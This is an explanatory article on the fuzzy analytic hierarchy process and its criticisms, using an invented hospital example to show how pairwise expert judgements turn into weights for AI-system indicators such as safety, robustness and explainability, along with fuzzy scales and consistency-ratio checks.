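# Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process for weighting the evaluation indicators of AI systems, and its criticisms

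## Indicators, weights and pairwise comparisons

In the fuzzy analytic hierarchy process, or fuzzy AHP, experts compare a set of qualities two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. A short calculation converts their answers into weights, one per quality, which add up to 1. Planners and engineers have used the method to choose suppliers, wind-farm sites and wastewater treatments. Some researchers now use it to combine an AI system's scores for qualities such as safety, robustness and explainability into a single score.

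"Fuzzy" refers to how the method records experts' comparisons. In the original analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which dates from the 1970s, each comparison is recorded as a single number, such as 3 if an expert judges safety to be three times as important as robustness. Fuzzy AHP uses a range instead, with a most plausible value inside it. Most of the other steps are the same as in the original, known as ordinary AHP, so this section describes that version first.

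### Why the scores need weights

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems to answer patients' questions. Testers have scored both from 0 to 1 on three indicators. An indicator is any quality on which the systems are scored; decision analysts call it a "criterion" and call the systems "alternatives". Safety is how well a system avoids harmful answers, robustness is how well it handles odd or hostile input, and explainability is how easily staff can see why it gave an answer. The scores in this example are invented.

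| | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.767 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.633 |

A is well ahead on the plain average, which gives each of the three indicators a weight of one third. A tenth of a point of explainability therefore counts as much as a tenth of a point of safety, though a hospital might not value them equally.

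Measurements can sometimes determine the weights. In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1999), Thomas Saaty, the mathematician who devised AHP, gives the example of a family choosing between three houses. Price and remodelling costs are both in dollars, so the family can add them. The three prices total $1,000,000 and the three remodelling bills $300,000, which amounts to giving price a weight of about 0.77 and remodelling 0.23, without anyone having to offer an opinion. No exchange rate links floor area and style to dollars or to each other, so the weights then have to come from the top down, from what the family wants out of a house.

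Nearly all the indicators in an AI evaluation lack a common unit. For example, no common unit exists for a refusal rate, accuracy under attack and a panel's rating of explanations. Further testing will not produce one, so somebody has to judge how much each indicator should count.

Once the weights exist, the rest is simple arithmetic. The evaluator multiplies each of a system's scores by the weight of that indicator and adds the results:

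total score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the system's scores on the n indicators and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. This is the weighted sum.

Saaty named the method after the hierarchy in which he arranged such problems. The goal (pick a system for the hospital) is at the top. Below it are the indicators, then any sub-indicators, and at the bottom the systems themselves. In the full procedure, experts also compare the systems in pairs under each indicator to produce the scores. An evaluator who already has test results can skip that step, since AHP also allows each option to be rated individually. The pairwise comparisons then supply only the weights.

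A car buyer's choice among five makes shows how much the weights can matter. Williams and Crawford (1980) worked through this example in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, written at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force. One make received 0.524 of the points for status, more than the other four combined. But the buyer's judgements gave status a weight of only 0.089, compared with 0.411 for size, and that make finished fourth.

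### Turning words into ratios

*A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) set out the theory of deriving weights from pairwise comparisons. Asking experts for the weights directly would be simpler, but Saaty preferred pairs because the answers overlap. An expert who has compared safety with robustness, and robustness with explainability, has already implied something about how safety compares with explainability. Asking about that pair as well gives a second reading of the same opinion and a way to check how consistent the judgments are.

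The expert answers in words, and a fixed scale supplies the numbers.

| Number | Meaning in Saaty's 1977 paper |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance |
| 3 | Weak importance of one over the other |
| 5 | Essential or strong importance |
| 7 | Demonstrated importance |
| 9 | Absolute importance |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Compromises between neighbouring judgements |

The labels have changed since (by 1999 Saaty was calling a 3 "moderate"), but the numbers are the same. Each number is a ratio, so a 5 means that the first indicator should have five times the weight of the second, whether or not the expert was thinking in multiples. The words and numbers match least well at the lower end of the scale. Saaty explained a 3 as meaning that experience "slightly" favours one item, but in the calculation that item counts as having three times the weight of the other.

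Saaty ended the scale at 9 partly for psychological reasons. He wanted steps of one unit, few enough for people to hold them all in mind at once. Experiments by the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can compare about seven things at a time, give or take two, so he chose the upper limit of nine. Williams and Crawford called the choice of scale "somewhat arbitrary".

The scale's maximum of 9 also prevents people from expressing some opinions. In one of Saaty's examples, on the wealth of nations, the United States rated 4 against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union rated 7 against China. Multiplying these gives 28 for the United States against China, but the table could only show 9. Saaty therefore recommended comparing similar items and splitting very unequal ones into groups.

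### The comparison matrix and the weights

An expert who advises the hospital might rate safety 3 against robustness and 5 against explainability, and robustness 2 against explainability. These three ratings fill a comparison matrix, in which each row shows how one indicator compares with the others.

| | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
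| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.648 |
| Robustness | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.230 |
| Explainability | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.122 |

The expert only has to fill in the upper half of the comparison matrix, because each entry below the diagonal is the reciprocal of its mirror entry above. If safety is 3 times as important as robustness, for example, robustness is a third as important as safety. The diagonal entries are all 1, since each indicator is as important as itself. Comparing n indicators therefore takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 3 for three indicators, 15 for six and 45 for ten.

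The last two columns show the quickest way to calculate weights from the judgements. The first step is to find the geometric mean of each row, which is the nth root of the product of its n entries. For safety that is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.466. For robustness it is the cube root of 1/3 × 1 × 2, or 0.874, and for explainability the cube root of 1/5 × 1/2 × 1, or 0.464. The three means add up to 3.804. Dividing each mean by that total gives weights of about 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122, which sum to 1.

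Saaty calculated the weights differently. He started from an ideal case in which every judgement equals the true ratio of two weights. In that case, multiplying any entry in safety's row by the weight of that column's indicator gives safety's own weight. With the hospital expert's judgements, the first entry gives 0.65, the robustness entry gives 0.69 (3 × 0.230) and the explainability entry gives 0.61 (5 × 0.122). These estimates differ because her judgements are slightly inconsistent. She rated safety 3 times as important as robustness, and robustness 2 times as important as explainability, which implies that safety is 6 times as important as explainability, but she answered 5.

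Saaty's solution was to look for the weights at which each row's estimates add up to the same multiple of that row's weight. In matrix notation this is

Aw = λw

where A is the comparison matrix, w the list of weights and λ the multiple. Mathematicians call w an eigenvector of A and λ its eigenvalue. A matrix can have several, and Saaty took the one with the largest λ, the principal eigenvector, because a classical theorem guarantees that its entries are all positive and that, once they sum to 1, no other set will do. If the judgements fit together perfectly, λ equals n. Otherwise it is larger, and the excess is the starting point for the consistency ratio, the usual check on a matrix. For the hospital's matrix λ is 3.004, very close to 3.

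With three indicators, the eigenvector and the geometric mean always give identical weights. With four or more they can differ, and Williams and Crawford argued that the geometric mean is the better choice. They assumed that each judgement is a true ratio multiplied by a random error, and that the logarithms of these errors are independent, average zero and are equally variable. Under these assumptions, the geometric means give the most precise estimate of the logarithms of the weights of any linear, unbiased method. In their simulations the two methods did about equally well when errors were small, and the geometric mean did better as the judgements became more inconsistent. Reversing every question ("how much less important?") also turns the geometric means into their reciprocals, which is not generally true of the eigenvector.

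In practice, the eigenvector and the geometric mean often give similar weights. When five cars were compared on status, some of the judgements clashed badly, but both methods ranked the cars in the same order. The eigenvector gave the leading make a weight of 0.524, and the geometric mean gave it 0.531. The choice of method matters more in the fuzzy version, because multiplying and taking roots is much easier to extend to ranges than finding eigenvectors.

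### What the scale does to the result

With the expert's weights, system A scores 0.6 × 0.648 + 0.9 × 0.230 + 0.8 × 0.122 = 0.693, and system B scores 0.717. The order has reversed, and B now leads because of its safety score, which is presumably what an expert who puts safety first would want.

The lead depends on the scale as well as on her opinions. If her verbal judgments stay the same but the steps between the numbers are halved, so that the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 9, her 3 becomes a 2, her 5 becomes a 3 and her 2 becomes 1.5. The weights are then 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182, and A leads again, by 0.718 to 0.691.

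Saaty defended the 1–9 scale by experiment. He took five problems with known answers, converted the same verbal judgements into numbers with his scale and 25 others, and compared the resulting weights with the true values. His scale did best overall, and some of its weights were close to the true values. In the comparison of seven countries' wealth, the United States received a weight of 0.429, and its actual share of their combined gross national product was 0.413. The Soviet Union received 0.231 against an actual 0.225. China's weight was less accurate, at 0.021 against 0.043. In the comparison of six cities' distances from Philadelphia, Tokyo received 0.397 of the total distance against a true share of 0.361, and London received 0.164 against 0.177.

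This is decent evidence that pairwise comparisons on the 1–9 scale can recover quantities that people already know roughly. It is harder to say how far the evidence applies to the hospital. The test that favoured the scale for distances and national wealth can't be repeated there, because nobody can look up the true ratio of safety to explainability. Saaty also pointed out that good agreement among the judgements does not mean that they correspond to reality.

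### Weights further down the hierarchy

Real evaluations usually have more than three indicators, and often break each one into parts. Suppose the hospital divides safety into refusing harmful requests and protecting private data, and the expert rates the first a 3 against the second. With only two items, this rating alone determines their weights within safety, which are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying these by the weight of safety gives their shares of the whole evaluation, which are 0.648 × 0.75 = 0.486 for refusals and 0.648 × 0.25 = 0.162 for privacy. With more levels, each item's weight is multiplied by the weights of all the items above it.

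Grouping the indicators reduces the number of judgements experts have to make. Nine indicators in one list need 36 pairwise judgements, while three groups of three need 12, with 3 between the groups and 3 within each group. Grouping may also improve the judgements, since Saaty expected comparisons to become unreliable when people had to weigh more than about nine items against each other.

Whoever draws the hierarchy therefore influences the weights. When refusals and privacy are grouped under safety, their combined weight can never exceed 0.648, however the expert divides it. If they were listed separately beside robustness and explainability, the expert would compare each one with the other indicators, and their combined weight would not be limited to 0.648.

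### From single numbers to fuzzy ones

Saaty first worked on the analytic hierarchy process in the early 1970s, for a problem in contingency planning, and published the full theory in 1977. Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz published a fuzzy version in *A fuzzy extension of Saaty's priority theory* (1983). They drew on fuzzy set theory, introduced by Lotfi Zadeh in 1965, in which a thing can partly belong to a category. Buckley's *Fuzzy hierarchical analysis* (1985) adapted the geometric mean method to fuzzy judgements. In 1996 Chang proposed extent analysis, which derives weights from the degree of possibility that one fuzzy number exceeds another. Shapiro and Koissi's *Fuzzy Logic Modifications of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2014) identified these three fuzzy papers as among the most influential in the field, based on citations.

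For *When should Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process be used instead of Analytic Hierarchy Process?*, Chan, Sun and Chung (2019) searched Google Scholar for "fuzzy AHP" and found 815 publications for 2006 and 4,600 for 2018. They did not screen the results, so the figures include papers that only mention the method. In *Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, a review in the *International Journal of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Alharairi, Amin and colleagues (2025) selected 85 articles from 2019 to 2024 and sorted the applications into 33 fields, none of which is the evaluation of AI systems. Renewable energy had the most articles, with seven, followed by architecture, construction and environmental engineering with six each. This ranking is rough because the sample is small. An earlier survey that they cite covered 2,086 articles from 1994 to 2022.

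The reason for adding fuzzy numbers has hardly changed since 1983. Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz held that the ratios in a comparison matrix are "essentially fuzzy" because they express somebody's opinion. Buckley gave examples of people who would rather say "approximately 3 to 1", or "between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1", than commit to a figure. *Measuring inconsistency and deriving priorities from fuzzy pairwise comparison matrices* (Kubler, Derigent and colleagues, 2018) quotes the fuzzy-set theorist Didier Dubois, who thought it debatable to ask experts for precise ratios that they know only imprecisely. Chan, Sun and Chung report that Saaty was unpersuaded and thought judgements on his scale were already fuzzy enough.

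The hospital's expert gave safety a 3 against robustness, but she might have been nearly as comfortable with a 2 or a 4. A 4 would raise the weight of safety from 0.648 to 0.683 and strengthen system B's lead. A 2 would lower the weight to 0.595, and system A would then win narrowly, 0.709 to 0.706. Ordinary AHP reports a single set of weights and a single winner, so her hesitation doesn't show in the results unless someone repeats the calculation with other numbers.

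## Expressing judgements as fuzzy numbers

Fuzzy AHP includes an expert's uncertainty in each judgement. When the expert compares the importance of safety with that of robustness, for example, the analyst might enter (2, 3, 4) instead of 3. The middle number is the most plausible ratio, and plausibility falls to zero at 2 and 4. The three numbers are shorthand for this plausibility curve, an idea from fuzzy set theory.

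### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

A thing either belongs to an ordinary set or doesn't, but many everyday categories have no sharp boundary. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) gives the class of animals as an example. Dogs clearly belong to it and rocks clearly don't, but the status of starfish and bacteria is ambiguous. Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. Each fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives every candidate a number from 0 (not in the set) to 1 (fully in it). An ordinary set is the special case in which the function takes only the values 0 and 1.

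Zadeh also applied the idea to numbers "much greater than 1". In his example, the number 5 belongs to this set to a degree of 0.01, 10 to 0.2, 100 to 0.95 and 500 fully. He called such a function "precise, albeit subjective". The degrees are exact, but someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

Fuzzy AHP represents each verbal judgement as a fuzzy set of ratios. In the set for "moderately more important", for example, a ratio of 3 might belong fully, 2.5 to a degree of 0.5, and 1.5 not at all.

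Zadeh insisted that the notion behind these degrees is "completely nonstatistical", although they look like probabilities. A degree of 0.5 for the ratio 2.5 means that 2.5 is a middling example of what "moderately" covers, not that the true ratio has an even chance of being 2.5. The degrees therefore don't need to add up to 1, and nobody can check them by counting how often something happens.

### Triangular fuzzy numbers

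Most fuzzy AHP studies use the simplest useful membership function, a triangle. A triangular fuzzy number (l, m, u) has its peak at m and its feet at l and u. Its membership function μ is

μ(x) = (x − l)/(m − l) for x between l and m

μ(x) = (u − x)/(u − m) for x between m and u

μ(x) = 0 for every other x

For the triangular fuzzy number (2, 3, 4), the ratio 2.5 has a membership degree of (2.5 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 0.5, and 3.8 has a membership degree of (4 − 3.8)/(4 − 3) = 0.2. An ordinary 3 is the triangle (3, 3, 3), which has no width.

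The spread is the distance from m to each end of the triangle's base. Vinogradova-Zinkevič (2023) explains in *Comparative Sensitivity Analysis of Some Fuzzy AHP Methods* that a wider base means the expert is less confident. The spread can differ on the two sides of m. For example, an expert who is sure that safety matters at least twice as much as robustness, but has little idea of the upper limit, might choose (2, 3, 6).

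A horizontal slice through the triangle at height α, called an α-cut, covers the ratios that belong to a degree of at least α. It runs from l + α(m − l) to u − α(u − m). For (2, 3, 4), the slice at α = 0.5 runs from 2.5 to 3.5.

### Adding, multiplying and inverting

Calculating weights involves multiplying judgements, adding the results and dividing by a total. Each operation has a rule for triangles.

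| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (l₁ + l₂, m₁ + m₂, u₁ + u₂) | (2, 3, 4) + (1, 2, 3) = (3, 5, 7) |
| Multiplication | (l₁l₂, m₁m₂, u₁u₂) | (2, 3, 4) × (1, 2, 3) = (2, 6, 12) |
| Reciprocal | (1/u, 1/m, 1/l) | 1/(2, 3, 4) = (1/4, 1/3, 1/2) |

The upper limit of a triangular fuzzy number determines the lower limit of its reciprocal, and vice versa. If safety is at most 4 times as important as robustness, then robustness is at least a quarter as important as safety. Taking the reciprocal also makes a symmetrical triangle asymmetrical. The reciprocal of (2, 3, 4) is (1/4, 1/3, 1/2), whose peak is 0.083 above its lower end and 0.167 below its upper end.

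Some operations that cancel in ordinary arithmetic don't cancel in fuzzy arithmetic. Multiplying 3 by 1/3 gives 1, but multiplying (2, 3, 4) by its reciprocal gives (1/2, 1, 2). The rules treat the two triangles as unrelated, although one was calculated from the other, and the vagueness builds up with each step.

The multiplication rule is also only an approximation. It gives the correct peak and feet, but the true product has curved sides instead of straight ones. For example, the α-cuts at half height run from 2.5 to 3.5 for (2, 3, 4) and from 1.5 to 2.5 for (1, 2, 3), so the α-cut of their true product runs from 3.75 to 8.75. The triangle given by the rule, (2, 6, 12), runs from 4 to 9 at the same height. Eljaoui, Melliani and Chadli derived the exact curves in *Multiplication Operation and Powers of Trapezoidal Fuzzy Numbers*. They also corrected an earlier article that had applied the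 simple rule to negative numbers, for which even the feet can be wrong. Fuzzy AHP avoids that problem because ratios of importance are always positive.

An error of a quarter of a point hardly matters when the product runs from 2 to 12, but the error grows with repeated multiplication. The product of four judgements of (1, 2, 3) should run from about 5.1 to 39.1 at half height, but the approximate triangle (1, 16, 81) runs from 8.5 to 48.5. Giachetti and Young (1997) found in *Analysis of the Error in the Standard Approximation Used for Multiplication* that the error can become large enough in simple circumstances to produce wrong results.

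The geometric mean method partly corrects the approximation error because it takes a root after multiplying. In this example, the fourth root of the exact product is (1, 2, 3) again, and the fourth roots of 1, 16 and 81 give the same triangle. The correction is imperfect when the judgements are unequal. Buckley avoided the approximation by working with α-cuts, as Shapiro and Koissi describe, while van Laarhoven and Pedrycz accepted it.

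### From words to triangles

Experts usually choose a phrase such as "strongly more important", and the analyst uses a published scale to convert it to a triangular fuzzy number. Vinogradova-Zinkevič lists seven such scales. Three of them show how much the scales can differ.

| Judgement | Narrow scale | Narrow scale with vague equality | Wide scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (1, 1, 1) | (1/2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |
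| Between equal and moderate | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 4) |
| Moderate | (2, 3, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | (1, 3, 5) |
| Strong | (4, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 6) | (3, 5, 7) |
| Very strong | (6, 7, 8) | (6, 7, 8) | (5, 7, 9) |
| Extreme | (9, 9, 9) | (8, 9, 10) | (7, 9, 9) |

All the scales use Saaty's original numbers as peaks and differ only in spread. On the wide scale, "moderate" extends down to 1, the ratio for equal importance, and overlaps with "strong". On the narrow scales, "moderate" and "strong" meet only at 4, where both have a membership degree of 0.

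The narrow scale, which Alharairi and colleagues give as their example, represents equal importance as exactly 1. That is sensible on the diagonal of the matrix, where an indicator is compared with itself, but less so when an expert calls two different indicators equally important, because she could easily be as unsure of that judgement as of any other. The triangle (1/2, 1, 2) allows for her doubt and treats both indicators alike, since its reciprocal is also (1/2, 1, 2).

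The wide scale represents "equal" as (1, 1, 3), which is harder to defend. The reciprocal is (1/3, 1, 1), so the row indicator can be up to three times as important as the column indicator but never less important. An expert who answers "equal" therefore gives a slight advantage to whichever indicator the analyst listed first.

The narrow scale defines "extreme" as exactly 9, which implies that an expert has no doubt about the ratio when it is largest. *Deciding Technosignature Search Strategies* (Sánchez-Lozano, Peña-Asensio and Socas-Navarro, 2024), which ranked ways of looking for extraterrestrial technology, used (8, 9, 9) instead. This allows for doubt below 9 but not above it, so it at least stays within Saaty's scale.

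Scales also differ in how many phrases they offer. *A review of fuzzy AHP methods for decision-making with subjective judgements* (Liu, Eckert and Earl, 2020) covered 109 articles. According to Vinogradova-Zinkevič, the review found 43 scales with five levels and 34 with nine. She also cites a comparison of 78 scales by Triantaphyllou and colleagues, in which no scale was best under all conditions.

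### Who chooses the spread?

The spread is supposed to record the expert's uncertainty, but the analyst usually chooses it, often by copying a scale from an earlier paper. Two experts who both answer "strong" get the same (4, 5, 6), even if one is certain and the other is close to guessing. *Calibrated fuzzy AHP for current bank account selection* (Ishizaka and Nguyen, 2013) reviewed the literature and found 27 different sets of membership functions. None of the reviewed papers justified its choice. Only one asked the decision-maker to draw the functions, and it gave no guidance on how to do so.

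Ishizaka and Nguyen tried to measure the spread for each person. They showed participants geometric figures of different sizes and asked them to compare the areas in words. Because the true ratios were known, the researchers could see which ratios each person had in mind when using a phrase. The lowest, average and highest of these ratios became l, m and u.

In one of their illustrations, a participant calls the difference "very strong" for three pairs of figures whose true ratios are 4, 4.5 and 7. By this rule, "very strong" means about (4, 5.2, 7) to that person, a wider and lower triangle than the (6, 7, 8) given by the narrow scale. If people differ this much in what they mean by a phrase, the peaks of the standard scales need calibrating as much as the spreads do.

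The researchers used the procedure with forty students at the University of Portsmouth, who were judging what mattered in a bank account. The procedure improves on copying a scale, but it assumes that people mean the same thing by "very strong" when they compare areas as when they compare importance. This is hard to test, because importance has no true ratio to check the answers against. The procedure also measures how loosely a person uses a phrase in general, so it can't show that the person was sure about safety against robustness but unsure about robustness against explainability.

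### The hospital's judgements in fuzzy form

On the narrow scale, the hospital expert's answers of 3, 5 and 2 become (2, 3, 4), (4, 5, 6) and (1, 2, 3). The reciprocal rule then gives the entries in the lower half of the matrix.

| | Safety | Robustness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 4) | (4, 5, 6) |
| Robustness | (1/4, 1/3, 1/2) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Explainability | (1/6, 1/5, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

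The middle numbers are the same as in the ordinary matrix, so only the outer numbers are new. The triangular fuzzy number (2, 3, 4) happens to suit the expert, who would have been nearly as comfortable with a 2 or a 4, but nobody asked her what range would suit her other two answers.

A spread of one point either side also represents different amounts of doubt at different points on the scale. Because the judgements are ratios, the doubt depends on how many times larger the upper limit is than the lower one, which is 1.5 times in (4, 5, 6) and three times in (1, 2, 3). Her judgement of robustness against explainability is therefore recorded as much vaguer than her judgement of safety against explainability, although she gave no reason for the difference.

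### Trapezoids and hesitant answers

A triangular fuzzy number has a single most plausible value. A trapezoidal fuzzy number is better suited to experts who find all the values within a range equally plausible. It is defined by four values, (a, b, c, d). Membership rises from 0 at a to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c, and falls back to 0 at d. When b and c are equal, the trapezoid becomes a triangle.

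Buckley's version of fuzzy AHP used trapezoids. Suppose the hospital's expert says that safety is between 2 and 4 times as important as robustness, but can't narrow it down further. The analyst could write (2, 2, 4, 4), which gives every ratio in that range full membership, or (1, 2, 4, 5), which also gives partial membership to ratios just outside it. The triangle (2, 3, 4) would imply that she favours 3. A trapezoid requires one more number than a triangle, and the analyst may have no better grounds for choosing it than for the other three.

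Hesitant linguistic terms address the same difficulty in words by letting the expert name several neighbouring phrases on the scale when one won't do. Examples are "between moderate and strong" and "at least strong", which on the scale above covers strong, very strong and extreme. The analyst then combines the phrases into one fuzzy number. A simple way is to use a trapezoid that spans them all, with its flat top running from the peak of the lowest phrase to the peak of the highest. With the narrow scale, "at least strong" becomes (4, 5, 9, 9) and "between moderate and strong" becomes (2, 3, 5, 6).

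Hesitant terms are more valuable than the extra corner because they give the expert control over part of the spread. She can be definite about one pair and hesitant about the next. An answer of "strong" still gives (4, 5, 6), while "at least strong" gives a much wider shape. The analyst still decides how wide each single term is. Researchers have used hesitant terms to weight indicators for language models.

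Many other kinds of fuzzy number exist. An intuitionistic fuzzy set, for example, records a degree of membership and a separate degree of non-membership. The two can add up to less than 1, and *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) describes the gap as hesitation. Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues considered several of these extensions but chose triangular fuzzy numbers, concluding that nobody had yet demonstrated an advantage of some forms over others. They also cited work in which the newer forms made results depend more heavily on the experts' judgements. Every extension also requires more numbers per judgement, although experts already had difficulty supplying one.

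### Fuzzy comprehensive evaluation

Fuzzy comprehensive evaluation often appears alongside AHP and is easy to confuse with fuzzy AHP. It uses degrees of membership to describe how well a system performs, whereas fuzzy AHP uses them to describe how much each indicator matters. The weights in a fuzzy comprehensive evaluation can be the single numbers that ordinary AHP produces.

The evaluator starts with a few grades, such as good, fair and poor, and records the degree to which the system belongs to each grade on each indicator. Suppose ten members of the hospital's staff try out system B. Six of them call its safety good, three call it fair and one calls it poor, which gives a row of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The other rows come from their votes on robustness and explainability. (These votes are invented.)

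| | Weight | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.648 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Robustness | 0.230 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Explainability | 0.122 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | 0.482 | 0.358 | 0.160 |

Each total is a weighted sum down a column. For "good" it is 0.648 × 0.6 + 0.230 × 0.3 + 0.122 × 0.2 = 0.482.

The evaluator can then report the grade with the highest total, which here is "good". Or she can give each grade a value, say 1 for good, 0.5 for fair and 0 for poor, and calculate the average as 0.482 × 1 + 0.358 × 0.5 = 0.661, which is closer to fair than to good. Reporting only the grade with the highest total leaves out how the remaining votes were distributed. The average includes every vote, but it depends on the values given to the grades.

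The same conflict appears in published work. *Research on Teaching Quality Evaluation of Interactive Mobile AI Smart Classrooms* (Liu, Guan and Efendiev, 2026) evaluated three university courses taught with AI tools. Ten experts compared the indicators on Saaty's scale, and ordinary AHP turned their answers into weights. Twenty teachers and students then graded each course from "excellent" to "very poor". Under the paper's stated rule, each course receives the grade with the highest membership, which makes all three excellent. But the conclusions put two of them in the "good" range because their average scores were 86.77 and 86.29, where excellent counted as 100 and good as 80.

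The membership degrees in that study are also the proportions of raters who chose each grade. Fourteen of the twenty raters called one course's objectives and content excellent, so their membership in "excellent" was 0.70. This figure measures disagreement between raters, and it would be the same if all twenty had been completely sure of their answers. Zadeh's starfish example shows a different kind of uncertainty, because one person can be unsure whether to call a starfish an animal.

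## Checking the consistency of the judgements

The hospital expert's answers are slightly inconsistent, since two of them imply a 6 for safety against explainability, but she answered 5. Analysts usually measure the size of such inconsistencies before relying on the weights. The standard measure is the consistency ratio (CR), and the standard rule is to accept a comparison matrix if its CR is at most 0.10.

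A matrix is consistent if every direct judgement equals the one implied by going through a third indicator:

aᵢₖ = aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ

Here aᵢⱼ is the judgement of indicator i against indicator j. Perfect consistency is rare. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, note that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible four-item matrices on the Saaty scale are consistent, or about one in 70,000. Experts don't answer at random, so their judgements are closer to consistent than that figure suggests, but the scale sometimes makes perfect consistency impossible, as *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* points out. For example, the judgement implied by an expert's other judgements may be above the scale's limit of 9.

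### From the eigenvalue to the consistency ratio

Saaty's check measures how far the principal eigenvalue, λmax, exceeds the number of indicators, n. Saaty and Tran (2007), in *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, show why the excess is zero only for a consistent matrix. The first step is to divide each judgement by the ratio of weights that it should match:

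εᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × wⱼ/wᵢ

A judgement that fits the weights exactly has an ε of 1. The hospital expert's three answers have ε values of 1.063 (safety against robustness), 0.941 (safety against explainability) and 1.063 (robustness against explainability). Because Aw = λw, the ε values in each row add up to λmax. For safety's row, the sum is 1 + 1.063 + 0.941 = 3.004.

Adding up all n rows therefore gives nλmax. The diagonal entries contribute n to this total. The other entries pair up across the diagonal as ε and 1/ε, and a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, nλmax is at least n + n(n − 1), which is n². So λmax can't be smaller than n, and it equals n only if every ε is 1.

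Saaty turned the excess into a consistency index:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

The same sum shows that the index is half the average of ε + 1/ε − 2 over all the pairs, so it measures the typical misfit in the matrix rather than the worst one.

Random answers give a benchmark for judging the size of a CI. Saaty and Tran filled the upper half of a matrix with random values from the 17 on the scale (1/9 to 9), completed the lower half with reciprocals and calculated the CI. They did this 50,000 times for each size of matrix and called the average the random index, RI. It came to 0.52 for three items, 0.89 for four, 1.25 for six and 1.49 for ten. The consistency ratio is

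CR = CI/RI

A CR of 0 means perfect consistency, and a CR of 1 means that the answers are as inconsistent as random ones are on average.

Published tables of the random index disagree for matrices of three items but nearly agree for larger ones. For three items, Obata and Shiraishi give 0.58, while *A Statistical Criterion of Consistency in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* gives 0.52, from simulations of at least 17,672 matrices. Smaller simulations may explain part of the gap. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, describe the index as an average over 500 matrices, few enough for chance to affect the second decimal place.

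With three indicators, λmax = 1 + r^(1/3) + r^(−1/3), where r is the implied judgement of the first indicator against the third, divided by the direct judgement. The table shows λmax for the expert's original answers and for a version in which she rates safety 1/2 against explainability instead of 5.

| Safety against explainability | r | λmax | CI | CR with RI = 0.52 | CR with RI = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
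| 5 | 1.2 | 3.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 3.726 | 0.363 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The altered answers are circular, with safety more important than robustness, robustness more important than explainability, and explainability more important than safety. The geometric mean method still produces plausible-looking weights from them, 0.379 for safety, 0.289 for robustness and 0.331 for explainability. These weights contradict two of her three answers by placing safety above explainability and explainability above robustness. The best argument for reporting the CR is that someone who saw only the weights would have no reason to suspect a problem.

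### Where the 0.10 limit comes from

Saaty first proposed 0.10 as a limit for the CI. He later applied the same limit to the CR so that matrices of different sizes would be judged by a comparable standard. Obata and Shiraishi write that the original threshold "had no theoretical basis", and they doubt that 0.10 represents the same degree of consistency for every matrix size. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) calls the 0.10 limit a rule of thumb.

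Saaty and Tran justified the limit of 0.10 by considering a measurement between 1 and 10. They reasoned that a change of a whole unit alters its identity and a change of a hundredth is negligible, so a tenth is the size of change that people can absorb while still recognising the original number. They also didn't want the limit much lower, because people need some inconsistency to take in new knowledge that changes their preferences. These arguments explain why the limit might be nearer to a tenth than to a hundredth, but not why it should be 0.10 rather than 0.05 or 0.15.

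In the hospital's example, matrices that pass the consistency check can lead to different choices of system. The first two answers imply a 6 for safety against explainability, but any whole number from 3 to 9 would keep the CR below 0.10. An answer of 3 gives weights of 0.594, 0.249 and 0.157, and system A then scores 0.706 to B's 0.703. With an answer of 9, B scores 0.732 to A's 0.680.

Saaty later tightened the limit to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four. *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP* (Garuti, 2018), a defence of the method, also uses 0.05 for three. Under this stricter limit, the choice of RI table can change the result. The answer of 3 fails if RI is 0.52 (CR = 0.052) but passes if RI is 0.58 (CR = 0.046).

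Researchers have proposed many other indices, but *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) describes matrices that are extremely inconsistent according to one index and almost consistent according to another. *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) cites an analysis of 18 indices by Pant and colleagues, who found no generally accepted set of properties that such an index should have. CR remains the standard largely because it came first and has a familiar cut-off.

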